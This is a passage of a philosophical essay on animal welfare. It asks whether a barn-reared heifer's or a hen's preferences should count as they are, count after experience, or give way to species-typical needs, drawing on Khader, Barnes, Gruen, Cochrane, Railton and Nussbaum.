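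The first condition is harder to meet. A heifer with good feed, a dry bed and companions might already have what a minimal idea of flourishing requires, in which case her preference for the barn would be changeable but harmless. But if she still chose the barn after long experience of a good field, it would be hard to keep believing that better conditions might change her mind, so her preference would no longer fit Khader's definition well.

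Khader also describes mistakes that well-meaning observers make, and people who observe animals can make all of them. One is to treat a choice as a settled preference when the person is making the best of a bad situation. A cow that stays in the barn because only the barn has a rich ration may still want to be outside. Charlton's cows used the pasture far more in the experiment that offered the ration in both places, although those cows also had more experience of grazing.

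Another mistake is to treat flourishing as a single quantity. Khader gives the example of a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex because, if she refused, she could lose the income and physical safety that her husband provides. Her choice does not show that she has stopped caring about her health. Similarly, a high-yielding cow may spend hours at the trough instead of lying somewhere comfortable outside because she needs to eat a great deal. This does not show that she is indifferent to where she lies.

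Khader also warns against mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. The committee that condemned chicken wire in 1965 may have made this mistake when it assumed hens would be better off on something else. Observers who share the human liking for green fields could make the same mistake about barns.

Bruckner's test fails for animals because it requires reflection. A heifer's steady return to the barn shows that her preference is stable, not that she endorses it. Rats in small cages also return steadily to opioids. The presumption still applies to animals, so anyone who wants to override an animal's choice bears the burden of proof.

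Bruckner also separates preferences that rest on false beliefs from preferences that have adapted. In the usual version of the fable, the fox has come to believe something false about the grapes, which is different from caring less about sweet fruit. A heifer who does not go out to the field may similarly believe that there is nothing for her there, or she may have no belief about the field at all. A week of good grazing could correct her ignorance. If she then goes out readily, there was little wrong with her tastes.

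This suggests that Dorsey's argument works particularly well for animals. Each of the common reasons for refusing, from fear to indifference, suggests what to do next, such as bringing in calm companions or treating a lame foot. Calling the heifer's preference adaptive adds nothing to that advice, so a farmer doesn't need to settle whether the word applies.

A restricted history still gives the farmer reason to check for ignorance and fear, which he might not bother to do with a cow that has spent years in both places. Elster's point about the fox also applies, because it concerns what a preference can justify. If the heifer really is content indoors, that may be a good reason not to force her out, but it is a poor defence of having raised her without pasture, since raising her that way is part of why she is content.

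### When contentment is good evidence

Once people learn to look for adaptive preferences, they can start to see them in any surprising choice. The debate on disability shows this danger. Many disabled people say that their lives go well or that they value being disabled, and others reply that they have merely adjusted to having fewer options. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her book, Elizabeth Barnes argues that this reply is unjustified for most such testimony. She calls the habit of dismissing it a testimonial injustice, which wrongs speakers because prejudice leads listeners to believe them less than they should.

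Barnes's argument is partly about circular reasoning. According to a review of her book *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers Sen and Nussbaum's account the most relevant to doubts about disabled people's testimony. On that account, a preference is suspect if it is for something that makes life worse. But whether disability makes life worse is the question at issue, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains, a critic cannot use the account to reject that testimony. The critic needs independent evidence, and without it prejudice can easily take its place.

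In surveys, most disabled people rate their lives highly, while outsiders guess much lower ratings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry also cites a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who found that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower on average than others do, and that people with certain disabilities rate it much lower. Outsiders were right that disabled people's ratings are lower on average, but they greatly exaggerated the difference.

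An observer of animals can make the same circular argument. Someone who calls the heifer's liking for the barn adaptive because cattle belong on grass, and then dismisses her choice for that reason, has ruled it out as evidence in advance. Independent evidence would include her health, signs of frustration such as repeated tongue movements, and what she does after exposure to pasture.

The encyclopedia entry adds that any test for adaptive preferences should apply equally to other experiences that change people's lives, such as moving to another country or having a child. So a pasture-reared cow's preference needs checking too. She also learned to like what she grew up with, and she may never have had a fair chance to try a good barn.

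People who become disabled as adults can compare life before and after, and people disabled from birth can learn about other lives by talking to those who live them. The inexperienced heifer, however, has known only the barn. We can learn less from her choice than from theirs because she has nothing to compare the barn with. This reason for caution does not depend on assuming that barns are bad.

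Her keeper also controls the barn, and in that respect it is more like a building without a ramp than a disability. A wheelchair user who is content with her body does not necessarily approve of the stairs. Barnes argues against carelessly dismissing people's judgements about their own bodies and lives, and it would be a misuse of that argument to defend confinement that someone else could end.

Much of what disabled people say describes how they get good things in unusual ways, rather than how satisfied they feel. The encyclopedia entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and who ran a psychotherapy practice, travelled, and made art by mouth or computer. Observers can look for something similar in animals. If a barn-reared heifer lies down comfortably, moves easily, grooms other cattle and explores new objects, that is better evidence that she lives well indoors than the number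 of hours she spends there. If she does none of these things, her reluctance to leave is no reason to think she is doing well.

According to the same entry, gaining an ability can be disruptive, just as losing one can, and some disabled people are reluctant to be cured partly for this reason. Moving to pasture is also disruptive for a cow, because she has to learn to graze and her rumen has to adjust to grass. If she is reluctant for these reasons, her reluctance may be reasonable, and during a short exposure she may experience the disruption before the benefits.

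### Wants that captivity has shaped

In an essay for the National Humanities Center, the philosopher Lori Gruen defines a captive as a normally functioning adult whom others confine and control, and who relies on them for basic needs. The definition covers both people in jail and animals on farms, in laboratories, in zoos and in homes. Gruen warns that a captive may think she is doing well because she has changed her desires to fit her captivity.

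The definition leaves out children, because they would depend on others anyway. By the same reasoning, it fits a grown cow better than a young calf, though many of a cow's later preferences form during its months in the barn as a calf.

One reply is that freedom is not valuable to animals for its own sake. Gruen quotes the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane, who argues that most animals cannot form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, so restricting their freedom does not seem to harm them in the way it harms people. On his view, keeping most animals captive is not objectionable if it causes them no pain. He would presumably see little wrong with keeping a healthy, contented heifer in a barn.

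Gruen accepts that perhaps no animal is autonomous in Cochrane's sense, but proposes a less demanding one. In her sense, an animal can be autonomous if it follows its own wants instead of wants that others impose on it or that are beyond its control, such as addictions. Animals choose what to do and whom to do it with, and some store food for later or make and break alliances. Gruen's sense is useful because it requires something animals can do, instead of the reflection that Elster and Bruckner rely on.

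It is difficult to decide which wants are an animal's own. A caged rat's craving for opioids is easy to classify. The heifer's liking for the barn is much harder, because she had no tastes about fields before the barn shaped her. A sociologist who commented on Gruen's essay raised this problem about people, drawing on Steven Lukes and Michel Foucault to argue that power can shape what people want before they have any settled interests. There is then no unshaped self to compare them with. This objection is persuasive for animals that have known only one kind of housing. A pasture-reared cow would be no closer to an unshaped self, since someone chose her surroundings too.

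Another part of Gruen's argument avoids the problem. She thinks freedom is valuable in itself as well as for what it brings, so a captive can lack something important even if all her wants are satisfied. If so, the farmer has a reason to open the gate that does not depend on how often the heifer uses it. Franks similarly suggests that motivation tests may undervalue having a choice at all.

### Deciding for this heifer and for the next calves

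A preference may be a reliable guide to one decision but not to another. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon separates preferences that mislead us about a person's well-being from preferences that mislead us about what justice requires. Begon holds that both kinds lack autonomy, but that only the first kind is irrational. So we can decline to base a policy on what someone wants without calling her a poor judge of her own life.

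This distinction is helpful on a farm. A five-year-old cow that has always lived indoors may still prefer the barn after two months of good grazing. If she does, her preference is now fairly good evidence about what suits her, and making her live outside could be unkind. It is much weaker evidence about how to house the calves born next spring, because they have no preferences about barns or fields yet and the farmer's decision will help form the ones they develop.

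If a farmer cites an older cow's contentment as a reason to keep calves inside, he repeats the mistake Elster found in the utilitarian's treatment of the fox. Gruen makes a similar distinction for wild animals bred in captivity. She argues that many could not survive release, but that this is a reason to care for them well and to stop breeding more.

The farmer can therefore let the older cow stay in and still put the calves on grass in their first or second summer, when the evidence suggests they will take to it most easily. He would then follow the cow's choice where it is informative, but not where it results from his own earlier decisions. If some of those calves later prefer the barn, he will have better grounds for trusting that preference.

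## Counting choices as they are or asking what an experienced animal would choose

A farmer might trust an older cow's choice to stay indoors when deciding how to house her, but not when deciding how to house the next calves. The as-given standard and the informed-preference standard both leave the decision to the animal. They differ mainly in whether to count the choice it makes now or the one it makes after experiencing the options.

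### The case for taking choices as they are

An individual animal's choices show preferences that a species average leaves out. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, treats a hen's preference as a gold standard for judging welfare, arguing that only the hen can tell us what matters to her. In an experiment by Nicol and her colleagues at Bristol, hens chose repeatedly between pairs of pens with different resources for foraging, perching and nesting. A hen was likely to pick the same pen in at least five of six trials. Hens that preferred pen A to B and B to C also chose A over C more often than chance would explain, which suggests they were comparing all the pens on one scale. But different hens preferred different pens, so giving every hen the most popular pen would have left some without the one they preferred.

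Bell (2004) argues in the philosophy thesis *Animal Minds* that the effort an animal puts into different things shows which it judges indispensable to its welfare. This claim is harder to accept when the animal is inexperienced.

Counting choices as they are also keeps human taste out of the decision, which avoids mistakes like the one about chicken wire. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, points out that our unease at seeing a confined animal does not show that the animal minds being confined, and that we may be reacting to its suffering rather than to the cage.

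The standard also fits an influential definition of welfare. *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?* (Birch, 2022) reports that Dawkins now holds that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and "has what it wants". She leaves conscious feelings out of the definition because scientists cannot yet reliably tell conscious from unconscious emotional states in animals. A bird that keeps flying into the bars of its cage wants to get out, so by her definition it has poor welfare whether or not anyone can prove that it feels distress.

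Birch objects that this makes it unclear why welfare matters morally. A paramecium, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, can be healthy and will back away from strong salt solution, yet ignoring its wants is at most a minor failing. The objection seems right, but it has little effect on decisions about cows and hens, because few people would give them the same moral status as a paramecium.

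Dawkins's definition does not specify whether "what it wants" means what an animal wants now or what it would want with more experience. A healthy heifer that has never been outside and stays in the barn has what she wants today, so she has good welfare on the first reading. On the second, her welfare depends on what she would want after a month on grass. If the barn makes her lame, that counts against it on either reading, because the definition also requires health.

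### Whether hens do better in the pens they choose

If an animal's own choices are a good guide to its welfare, animals living in conditions they would choose should show other signs of doing well. Paul, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing animal welfare*, tested this with 60 laying hens. The hens first spent 12 weeks in identical pens of middling quality. The researchers moved half of them, at random, to better pens with deep wood shavings, a dustbath, higher perches and a lined nest box, and gave them treats such as sweetcorn and chopped cheese. The rest went to pens half the size, with a wire floor and one low perch, where they heard white noise for four hours a day and got mild frights such as recorded dog barks or a squirt of water.

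At the end of the experiment, more than six months later, each hen made seven choices in a T-maze between a pen like her own and a pen like the one she had started in. Of the hens in the better pens, 22 of 30 mostly chose their own kind of pen, as did 7 of the 28 tested from the worse pens. Predicting that every hen would choose the better pen, as most did, would have been wrong for 15 of the 58, about a quarter.

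Some of the seven hens may have made mistakes or gone to check on the pen they liked less, as hens sometimes do. Others may really have preferred a simpler pen. Paul and colleagues suggest that larger, richer pens can widen the gap between hens that compete well and hens that don't, so a timid hen might prefer a plainer one.

Hens that lived in the kind of pen they chose had a slower pulse when handled (309 beats a minute against 329). In the first round of measurements, after about six weeks in the new pens, they also foraged more and had lower blood glucose, which tends to rise with stress. The extra foraging may have come from the wood shavings in the better pens, where 22 of these 29 hens lived. The lower glucose is better evidence for individual preference, because hens in the better pens did not have lower glucose as a group. However, the researchers recorded the hens' choices about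 20 weeks after that glucose reading, and the difference in glucose had disappeared by the second round.

The quality of the pen predicted some things that a hen's own choice did not. Hens in the better pens had denser and stiffer leg bones and drier droppings, a sign of less stress. A hen that likes a bare pen may still get weak bones in it, which is a good reason to consider both an animal's health and what it wants, as Dawkins does.

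The researchers also tried to measure mood. They trained 24 of the hens to peck an orange circle of one shade for a mealworm and to avoid another shade, which brought a puff of air when pecked. They then showed the hens shades in between. A hen that pecks at these ambiguous shades is acting as if she expects a reward, which researchers interpret as a sign of a better mood. After six weeks, hens living in pens they would later choose pecked at more of the ambiguous circles than the other hens did, but after 24 weeks the difference was no longer significant. The early difference was also not significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons in the study.

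Paul and colleagues suggest that the hens may have got used to their conditions, much as people's happiness often moves back towards its earlier level after a lottery win or a serious injury. There is little evidence for this, but if hens do adapt, their mood after months in a poor pen would do little to show that the pen is acceptable.

The experiment gives modest support to respecting individual preferences, but it did not really test the as-given standard, because every hen had already lived for months in both kinds of pen. The hens were choosing from experience, unlike a heifer facing a field for the first time.

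### Whether confinement can harm a contented animal

Few people would apply the as-given standard to humans in every case. Cochrane imagines a slave brought up to want, above all, to serve her master. She gets what she wants, yet most of us think she would be better off free. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life that is secretly a television programme, and most viewers think he would be better off knowing. If their contentment does not justify their captivity, we can fairly ask why the heifer's contentment should justify hers.

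Cochrane bases his answer on the view that most people, unlike most animals, can reflect on how they want to live. A gymnast bred, raised and trained from birth for the sport has lost the chance to choose another life, but Cochrane argues that a show-jumping horse would not have planned one. A dog with a kind owner can pursue his wants for food, company and exercise without being free.

Cochrane does not excuse most confinement of animals. He says that animals in cramped cages have a strong interest in getting out, because they suffer there, and that social animals such as horses and dogs necessarily suffer if kept alone. He would also ban keeping great apes, whales and dolphins, since they may be able to reflect on their lives as people do.

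Hadley (2013), in *Liberty and valuing sentient life*, replies that animals do have an interest in liberty for its own sake. He argues as a pragmatist, starting from what people already value in practice, in this case their widespread concern about animal pain and suffering. He aims to show that even this ordinary concern, which many people think has little to do with animal liberation, is compatible with abolishing harsh confinement. The reply is effective against anyone who thinks that only radicals could object to cages. It does less to settle whether animals may be kept in a comfortable barn, because Cochrane already condemns confinement that causes suffering, and he and Hadley disagree about confinement that doesn't.

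*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, another reply to Cochrane, rejects his requirement that an animal be able to reflect on its goals to have an interest in liberty, and argues that being able to act as an agent is enough. Cows plainly act as agents, but an opponent could accept this and still ask what a contented cow loses by being confined.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, Wilcox (2021) imagines Florence, a horse whose keeper plans every minute of her day so that all her desires are satisfied. She never chooses anything. In the wild she would have gone from wanting exercise to wanting to swim in a particular lake, and from wanting company to wanting a particular horse's company. The keeper cannot satisfy these more specific desires because Florence has never had the chance to form them.

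Wilcox concludes that liberty is good for animals in itself, but the example is useful even to someone who disagrees. Like Florence, the barn-reared heifer may have everything she wants partly because she has had so little to choose from. A test of her present preferences cannot detect whether this is the case.

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, reaches a similar result without assuming that freedom is good in itself. He borrows an example of two people who both want to be teachers. One could choose from ten careers, and the other could only teach or do nothing. Both get what they want today, but wants change, and the person with ten options is more likely to be satisfied later. Because we can't know which options someone will come to want, we can't supply the right ones and do without the freedom. Schmidt argues that this applies to animals as well.

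Schmidt's argument is another reason to leave the gate open for the heifer, even if she ignores it this month. It also weakens the as-given standard, because someone who cares about satisfying her wants should care about the ones she will have next year. But leaving a gate open costs much less than fencing and maintaining a field, and the argument does not show how much a farmer should spend on wants she may never develop.

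### From information to experience

Philosophers who define a person's good by her desires have long worried about desires that rest on ignorance. A common solution is to count only what she would want if she were fully informed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard on his stomach. Railton then imagines a Lonnie who knows all the relevant facts about his body and situation. This informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton concludes that clear fluids are what is good for him.

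Dos Santos (2025) argues in *O que é bom para os animais?* that welfare can't be based on what an animal would want if it were informed, because animals cannot form judgements about their own interests and so cannot become informed about them. A dog, for example, will never learn the facts about chocolate that would put him off it. Dos Santos therefore keeps animals' wants as the basis of their welfare, but uses healthy biological functioning to decide which wants count.

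He is right about the chocolate, but an informed person has experience as well as facts. Someone deciding whether to move to the country may know its rainfall and house prices and still learn more by living there for a month. A heifer can also learn by experience what grass tastes like, how the ground feels to lie on and where the shade is. Railton himself describes people improving their wants by trial and error. If the shop has no milk and Lonnie drinks something clear instead, he will feel better and is likely to want it next time, even if he doesn't understand dehydration.

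The informed-preference standard for animals replaces information with experience. It counts the choice an animal would make after living with each option long enough to use it competently and without fear, while still being free to leave. This standard is easier to apply to animals than the original is to people, because nobody can make a person fully informed to see what she wants, but a farmer can give a heifer a summer on grass before letting her choose.

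Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the uninformed one, who is ill and has to start from where he is, but an experienced cow can choose only for herself. She may head straight for a wet field at night because she knows how to graze and her rumen is used to grass, while a heifer might be miserable there on her first evening out. The farmer can learn from the experienced cow's choice what the heifer might come to prefer, but he still has to work out how to introduce her to it without a bad start.

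### Whether exposure reveals a preference or creates one

The most serious objection to the informed-preference standard is that exposure may create the preference it is supposed to reveal. If it does, a farmer who sees a heifer choose pasture after six weeks of access can't conclude that she wanted it all along.

If exposure can create a liking for pasture, it can also create a liking for a barn, a crate or whatever else an animal is kept in, and the owner of a crate could claim that his pigs chose it after adequate experience. The standard of adequate experience avoids this problem only if the animal gets to know all the options, not just the one its keeper favours.

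A preference may be a good guide even if it was created. If the heifer keeps choosing the field when the barn is open, stays healthy and shows no sign of distress, the field suits her as she is now. Parents who take a child to hear music may create a love of it, and few people would call that love less genuine because of how it began.

If going outside reveals a want that heifers already had, those that never go out lack something they want and may be frustrated. If it creates the want, they have missed a chance of enjoyment, which is less serious. A farmer with a limited budget could reasonably act sooner in the first case.

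An experiment could separate these possibilities better than existing pasture studies do. Researchers would take groups of heifers that had known only one barn and randomly assign half the groups to six weeks on pasture and half to six weeks in a second barn of equal comfort. Feed, water, company and handling would be the same in both places. Each group would then spend a few days in the other place, after which all the heifers could choose freely among the pasture, the second barn and their original barn.

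| What exposure does | Heifers given six weeks on pasture | Heifers given six weeks in the second barn |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a liking for whatever is familiar | Mostly choose the pasture | Mostly choose one of the barns |
| Reveals a want for pasture | Mostly choose the pasture | Switch to the pasture after a few days there |
| Has little effect | Mostly return to the original barn | Mostly return to the original barn |

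The right-hand column is the informative one. Both explanations predict that heifers with six weeks on grass will choose grass, so an experiment with only one kind of exposure cannot distinguish them.

The heifers might also acquire a taste for grass gradually, whatever they feel about unfamiliar barns. To test this, the researchers could give further groups two days, two weeks or six weeks on pasture and then measure how much weight each heifer would push to return to it. If the heifers already wanted pasture, the weight should rise quickly as their fear fades and then level off. If repetition is creating a taste, the weight should keep climbing. Heifers also take time to learn to graze, which could look like a growing taste, so the researchers should compare them only once they graze about equally well.

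It would also help to look for signs of the want before any exposure. In her doctoral work, Nicol found that hens moved far more than usual when she released them after one or two months of confinement. Aggression and huddling do not rebound in this way, because they depend mostly on the hen's current situation. Heifers that run and buck when first let out may be showing a similar build-up, but they may want room to move rather than grass, and a large yard might satisfy that.

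Some results would still be ambiguous. A heifer might be born with a weak interest in grass that develops only if she encounters grass at the right age. Exposure would then have partly revealed her preference and partly created it. Exposure mostly reveals the desire to dustbathe, since chicks want to bathe before they have ever encountered dust, while a preference for one particular field is probably mostly created by exposure.

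### When the order, the age or the animal changes the answer

The order in which an animal experiences its options might affect which one it prefers, although the informed-preference standard seems to assume that experience leads to one answer. Paul and colleagues cite experiments in which starlings that had been moved from enriched to plainer cages judged ambiguous signals more pessimistically than starlings kept in plain cages throughout. Rats that moved from plain to enriched cages became more optimistic. An animal that goes from a poor place to a good one may therefore rate the good place more highly than an animal that has always lived there. Hens may be less prone to this. Nicol reports that they seem to judge a situation without much regard to whether it is getting better or worse, but she warns that there has been little research on the question.

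Researchers can deal with most order effects by starting half the animals in the barn and half on pasture, then alternating each group between the two before the final choice. If the groups still choose differently after several weeks, the animals have no single informed preference between barn and pasture, and the researchers should report both results.

Age is harder to deal with because it can't be reversed. Motupalli's heifers took to pasture after a summer outside, while the cows he first introduced to it at 26 months hardly used it. If age explains the difference, a cow could have either of two informed preferences, depending on how old she was when she was introduced to pasture. Which one to use should depend on the decision being made. A decision about a five-year-old cow should be based on what she would choose after the best introduction anyone can give her now, because acting on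 a preference she might have formed as a calf would not help her.

The standard is also hard to apply when nobody can expose the animal to the alternative, perhaps because the farm has no field yet, and the farmer has to rely on what other animals chose. Connie Rosati raised a related problem for the human theory in 1995. To be fully informed, a person would have to know what many different lives are like from the inside. But how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it, and no one can have every character at once. And if becoming fully informed would change someone a great deal, it is unclear why that changed person should have authority over her now.

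An animal choosing between a barn and a field does not have to know every possible life, so the first part of Rosati's objection has less force here, but the question of authority remains. A cow raised on pasture differs from the barn heifer in grazing skill and perhaps in boldness. The pasture-raised cow's liking for the field shows what a cow can enjoy, but it may not be a reliable guide to what this heifer could come to enjoy.

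A better stand-in is an animal that started out like this one and then gained the experience. For a barn-reared heifer, that means other barn-reared heifers of the same breed that have spent a summer on grass. The prediction can still be wrong for an individual, as it was for about a quarter of the hens in the Bristol experiment. The farmer can plan the field from what the stand-ins chose, then watch what his own heifer does once she has spent time on grass.

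### Options that tempt an animal and harm it

Even an experienced animal can want things that harm it, because experience corrects a want only if the harm comes soon enough, and clearly enough, for the animal to connect it with what it did. Cochrane mentions dogs that eat until they are obese, and a dog that has overeaten for five years still wants to overeat. Dos Santos adds the example of an ox that drinks from a contaminated lake.

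The simplest reply is to combine informed preference with the health half of Dawkins's definition. The keeper would follow the animal's experienced choice unless the option does serious harm that the animal cannot learn about for itself. A dog, for example, could choose his walks and his company but not how much he eats. Dos Santos uses a broader test, which is whether a want fits the animal's biological nature. Health is easier to measure and leaves less room for the keeper's own ideas about how an animal should live.

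Even a health filter can let a keeper override too many of an animal's choices. Wilcox describes his dog Enzo, who likes to eat grass on walks and sometimes gets mild stomach trouble from it. If only the dog's overall satisfaction mattered, Wilcox would have to stop him whenever the discomfort slightly outweighed the pleasure. Most owners would think this fussy. The filter should therefore apply only to serious harms, and the keeper should have good evidence for them.

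Pasture tests whether people apply the filter fairly. Research linking pasture access to less lameness and mastitis counts in favour of the field, even if a heifer prefers the barn. But if a particular field gave cattle parasites or heat stress, the filter would count against it, however much they liked being there. A campaigner who cites health evidence only when it supports pasture is using the filter to justify a conclusion they had already reached.

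### Widening the options gradually

Most of the exposure experiments move an animal abruptly from one place to another and then offer a choice. In a 2015 article on farmed animal sanctuaries, which take in animals from farms for life, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka suggest a slower approach. They propose running sanctuaries as communities that the animals help to shape. Caretakers would start with a safe setting and what they know of the species, then offer more places, companions and activities and follow what each animal does with them. They would not assume that an animal's species determines what it will prefer, because a rescued animal may form friendships or habits that nobody expected.

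On a farm, this could begin with an open-sided yard next to the barn, with the heifer's usual feed and companions. When she uses the yard readily, the farmer opens a small paddock on dry days. He then adds night access, a larger field and perhaps an experienced cow or two. She can go back at each stage. If she keeps returning to the barn from the paddock but lies in the yard every afternoon, the farmer has learned that she likes open air more than grass, which a single choice between barn and field could not have shown him.

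This approach makes a frightening start less likely and gives the heifer a chance to form the finer preferences that Florence never had. It also brings the two standards closer together, because the farmer respects the heifer's choices at every stage, as the as-given standard requires, and those choices become better informed as her options widen.

However, the method works only if the animal keeps taking the next step. Motupalli's older cows hardly used their open gate, so a caretaker who followed their choices would have learned almost nothing about whether they could enjoy pasture. Some animals will need a push, so the farmer could lead them out in a familiar group for an hour or two each day, stay with them and open the gate home afterwards. If a healthy cow that grazes competently still hurries back after several weeks of this, he has good reason to let her stay in.

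People still decide which options cattle get, and a farm that sells milk will drop those that reduce milk production too much. Sanctuaries do not depend on what their animals produce, so they can offer a wider range and are a good place to learn what cattle choose. Farmers could then copy the popular options they can afford, though animals rescued from hard conditions may choose differently from a healthy commercial herd.

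## Using species-typical needs as the standard

A farmer can learn a good deal by gradually widening a heifer's options, but only if the heifer tries them. The species-typical standard does not depend on her cooperation, because it starts from what cattle need. This makes it attractive for animals with little experience, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what cattle need.

### Why Nussbaum does not simply add up preferences

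Nussbaum extended her capabilities approach to animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023), partly in answer to utilitarianism. A utilitarian who measures welfare by preferences would choose the policy that satisfies them most in total. Nussbaum objects that some of those preferences exist only because people treated the animals badly. In a passage quoted in *Animal Capabilities and Freedom in the City*, she traces many of them to "diseased relationships between animals and humans" and argues that counting them all equally would endorse an unjust status quo.

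Some wants never form in a restricted environment, so a count of the animal's wants leaves them out. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum (2006) observes that animals often don't miss what they don't know, and doubts that an animal cramped in a small cage all its life can dream of moving freely. But she still counts free movement as part of its flourishing, and thinks that even a comfortable immobility would be wrong for a horse or a gorilla. She disagrees with anyone who measures welfare only by pain and frustrated wants, since a comfortable, immobile horse may have neither.

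Nussbaum judges an animal's life against the form of life typical of its species. She holds that each creature is entitled to a decent level of opportunity in ten areas, including health, play, company and some control over its surroundings, and that what counts as decent depends on its species. To explain why she doesn't rely only on the individual's own abilities, she compares a chimpanzee with a child who has a mental disability. Some of their capacities may be similar, but the chimpanzee may be flourishing while the disability may cut the child off from friendships and a social life she could otherwise have had. By the same reasoning, being unable to graze deprives a cow but not a cat.

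People have to evaluate the species norm before they use it because, as Nussbaum says, nature is not particularly ethical. She thinks a tiger's ability to kill small animals has no value in itself. But a tiger that cannot use its predatory abilities may suffer from frustration, which matters. The Bronx Zoo found that a large ball on a rope, heavy enough to stand in for a gazelle, seemed to satisfy its tiger.

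According to *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* in The New Atlantis, Nussbaum defines injustice in her 2023 book as the wrongful thwarting of significant striving. This definition fits the hen that dustbathes on bare wire better than it fits the heifer, who is not trying to get to the field. Nussbaum would presumably reply that the barn kept the heifer from developing that striving, and that an animal can lack an opportunity without wanting it.

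### Captive animals without cages

Delon applies this approach to animals in cities. He takes three conditions for captivity from Gruen (confinement, control and dependence) and argues that many wild animals now meet them. Mountain lions in California's Santa Monica Mountains live between the ocean and a freeway, and risk death if they cross the freeway. Street pigeons can fly where they like, but many depend on people for food, and cities use spikes and plastic owls to keep them away.

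Many of these animals seem to do well. Coyotes, for example, survive at higher rates in urban areas and stay there, which might suggest that they like it. Delon argues that their preferences are poor evidence of what they would choose somewhere better, because coyotes had to adapt to changed conditions and formed their present preferences under them. Observers also see only the species that adapted, not the many that disappeared.

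He does not conclude that we should disregard every adapted preference. A preference formed in poor conditions can still be genuine, and acting on it can leave the animal better off overall. White-footed mice in New York, for example, do well in parks too small to support owls or foxes, and a mouse with no wish to leave such a park may be better off for it. Similarly, a heifer on a farm that will never have a field could be better off for liking the barn, since this spares her frustration.

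Delon also needs a baseline population to compare the animals with. He suggests basing the comparison on how the closest corresponding population lived before the city changed it, and on what people know about the species' behaviour and the animals living there now. He does not want to hold city animals to a romantic picture of rural life, and asks what a better city could offer them. Street pigeons never really lived in the wild, so he would compare them with a threshold of decent opportunities instead. It is also hard to find a baseline for dairy cattle, because their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. The closest available one is probably cattle that range freely with little human help.

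Nussbaum accepts more paternalism towards animals than towards adult humans. Delon reports that she thinks paternalism towards them is usually appropriate, as long as it respects each species' own way of pursuing a good life. A farmer who follows Nussbaum could put the heifer on grass for several weeks instead of only opening the gate. Keeping the heifer out permanently would be harder to defend, because choosing where to lie and when to eat is part of how cattle live.

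### Drawing up a list of needs for the domestic hen

The first step is to collect candidate needs, most of which come from studying wild relatives. *The Natural Behavior Debate* (Browning, 2019) reports Dawkins's 1989 finding that red junglefowl, the ancestors of domestic hens, spent a lot of time foraging even when people fed them regularly. This made foraging worth testing in domestic hens.

Feral hens, which descend from farm birds but live without keepers, are genetically closer to caged hens than junglefowl are. Observing them can show which junglefowl habits remain after domestication. But feral populations include only the lineages that survived without people, and these may be the ones that breeding changed least.

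Lifting a restriction gives evidence about the confined birds themselves. Nicol's hens, for example, moved far more than usual when they were released. The same test would miss huddling because it does not rebound, even though a cold hen still needs other hens to huddle with.

*A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) explains why a complete inventory of a species' behaviour would be a poor list of its needs. It argues that an animal's nature includes rules about when to do things. A pig pants when it is hot and huddles when it is cold. It needs to be able to do both, but nobody should chill a pig so that it can huddle. The paper also supports listing some activities separately from the purposes they serve, because a calf fed from a bucket may get enough milk and still have a strong, frustrated desire to suck.

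The next step is to test each candidate need. In *Farm animal welfare*, Dawkins (2023) shows that the results can depend on a bird's age and weight. Adult laying hens choose high perches for the night. Young meat chickens, which are heavier, prefer lower and more solid platforms, and small chicks sleep on the ground under their mother. An inspector who checked only whether birds were perching would misjudge the meat chickens and the chicks.

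A first version of the list for an adult laying hen might look like this.

| Candidate | Why it is a candidate | What else is known | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Junglefowl forage even when people feed them | Hens peck and scratch in litter as well as bathing in it | Yes |
| Dustbathing | Junglefowl do it, even when reared on wire | Hens new to litter soon work as hard for peat as experienced hens | Yes |
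| A nest for laying | Hens seek one out when they are about to lay | They keep using trap-nests that then shut them in | Yes |
| A high perch at night | Adult hens choose one | Birds reared without perches have trouble using them | Yes, with perches from an early age |
| Other hens | Chickens prefer to stay near the flock | Being separated distresses them | Yes |
| Room to walk and flap | Hens move much more after confinement | Some caged hens gradually stop trying | Yes |
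| Hatching and raising chicks | Junglefowl hens do it | Breeders have selected laying hens that seldom sit on their eggs | Uncertain |
| Escaping predators | Junglefowl have to | Animals avoid predators when they can | No, but provide cover |

The last two rows require the most judgement. Few people would release foxes into a barn so that hens could practise escaping, so the standard already involves more than recording what junglefowl do. Raising chicks is harder to decide. If a modern hen never tries to sit on her eggs, a keeper could say that she no longer needs to, or that breeders removed a behaviour that a good life for a hen should include.

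The list also cannot rank housing systems by itself. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) compares furnished ("enriched") cages with barns. The cages meet several of the listed needs but give a hen little room. Barns give her more room but often have higher death rates, so anyone choosing between them has to weigh health against the other needs.

### Where natural behaviour misleads

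Browning argues that natural behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for good welfare. Starvation, disease and flight from predators are natural but bad for the animal, while captive orangutans seem to benefit from playing computer games, which they would not do in the wild. Copying nature can even make welfare worse. Most zoos house tigers alone because wild tigers are largely solitary, but captive tigers appear to do better in pairs.

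Browning thinks the dispute is really about what welfare is. Some people think an animal does well if it lives in the way characteristic of its species, while she thinks its welfare depends on how its life feels to it. On her view, natural behaviour is good for an animal when it produces good experiences, and being natural adds nothing further. She suspects that people who disagree have a romantic picture of the wild, or confuse an animal's welfare with its success at surviving and reproducing.

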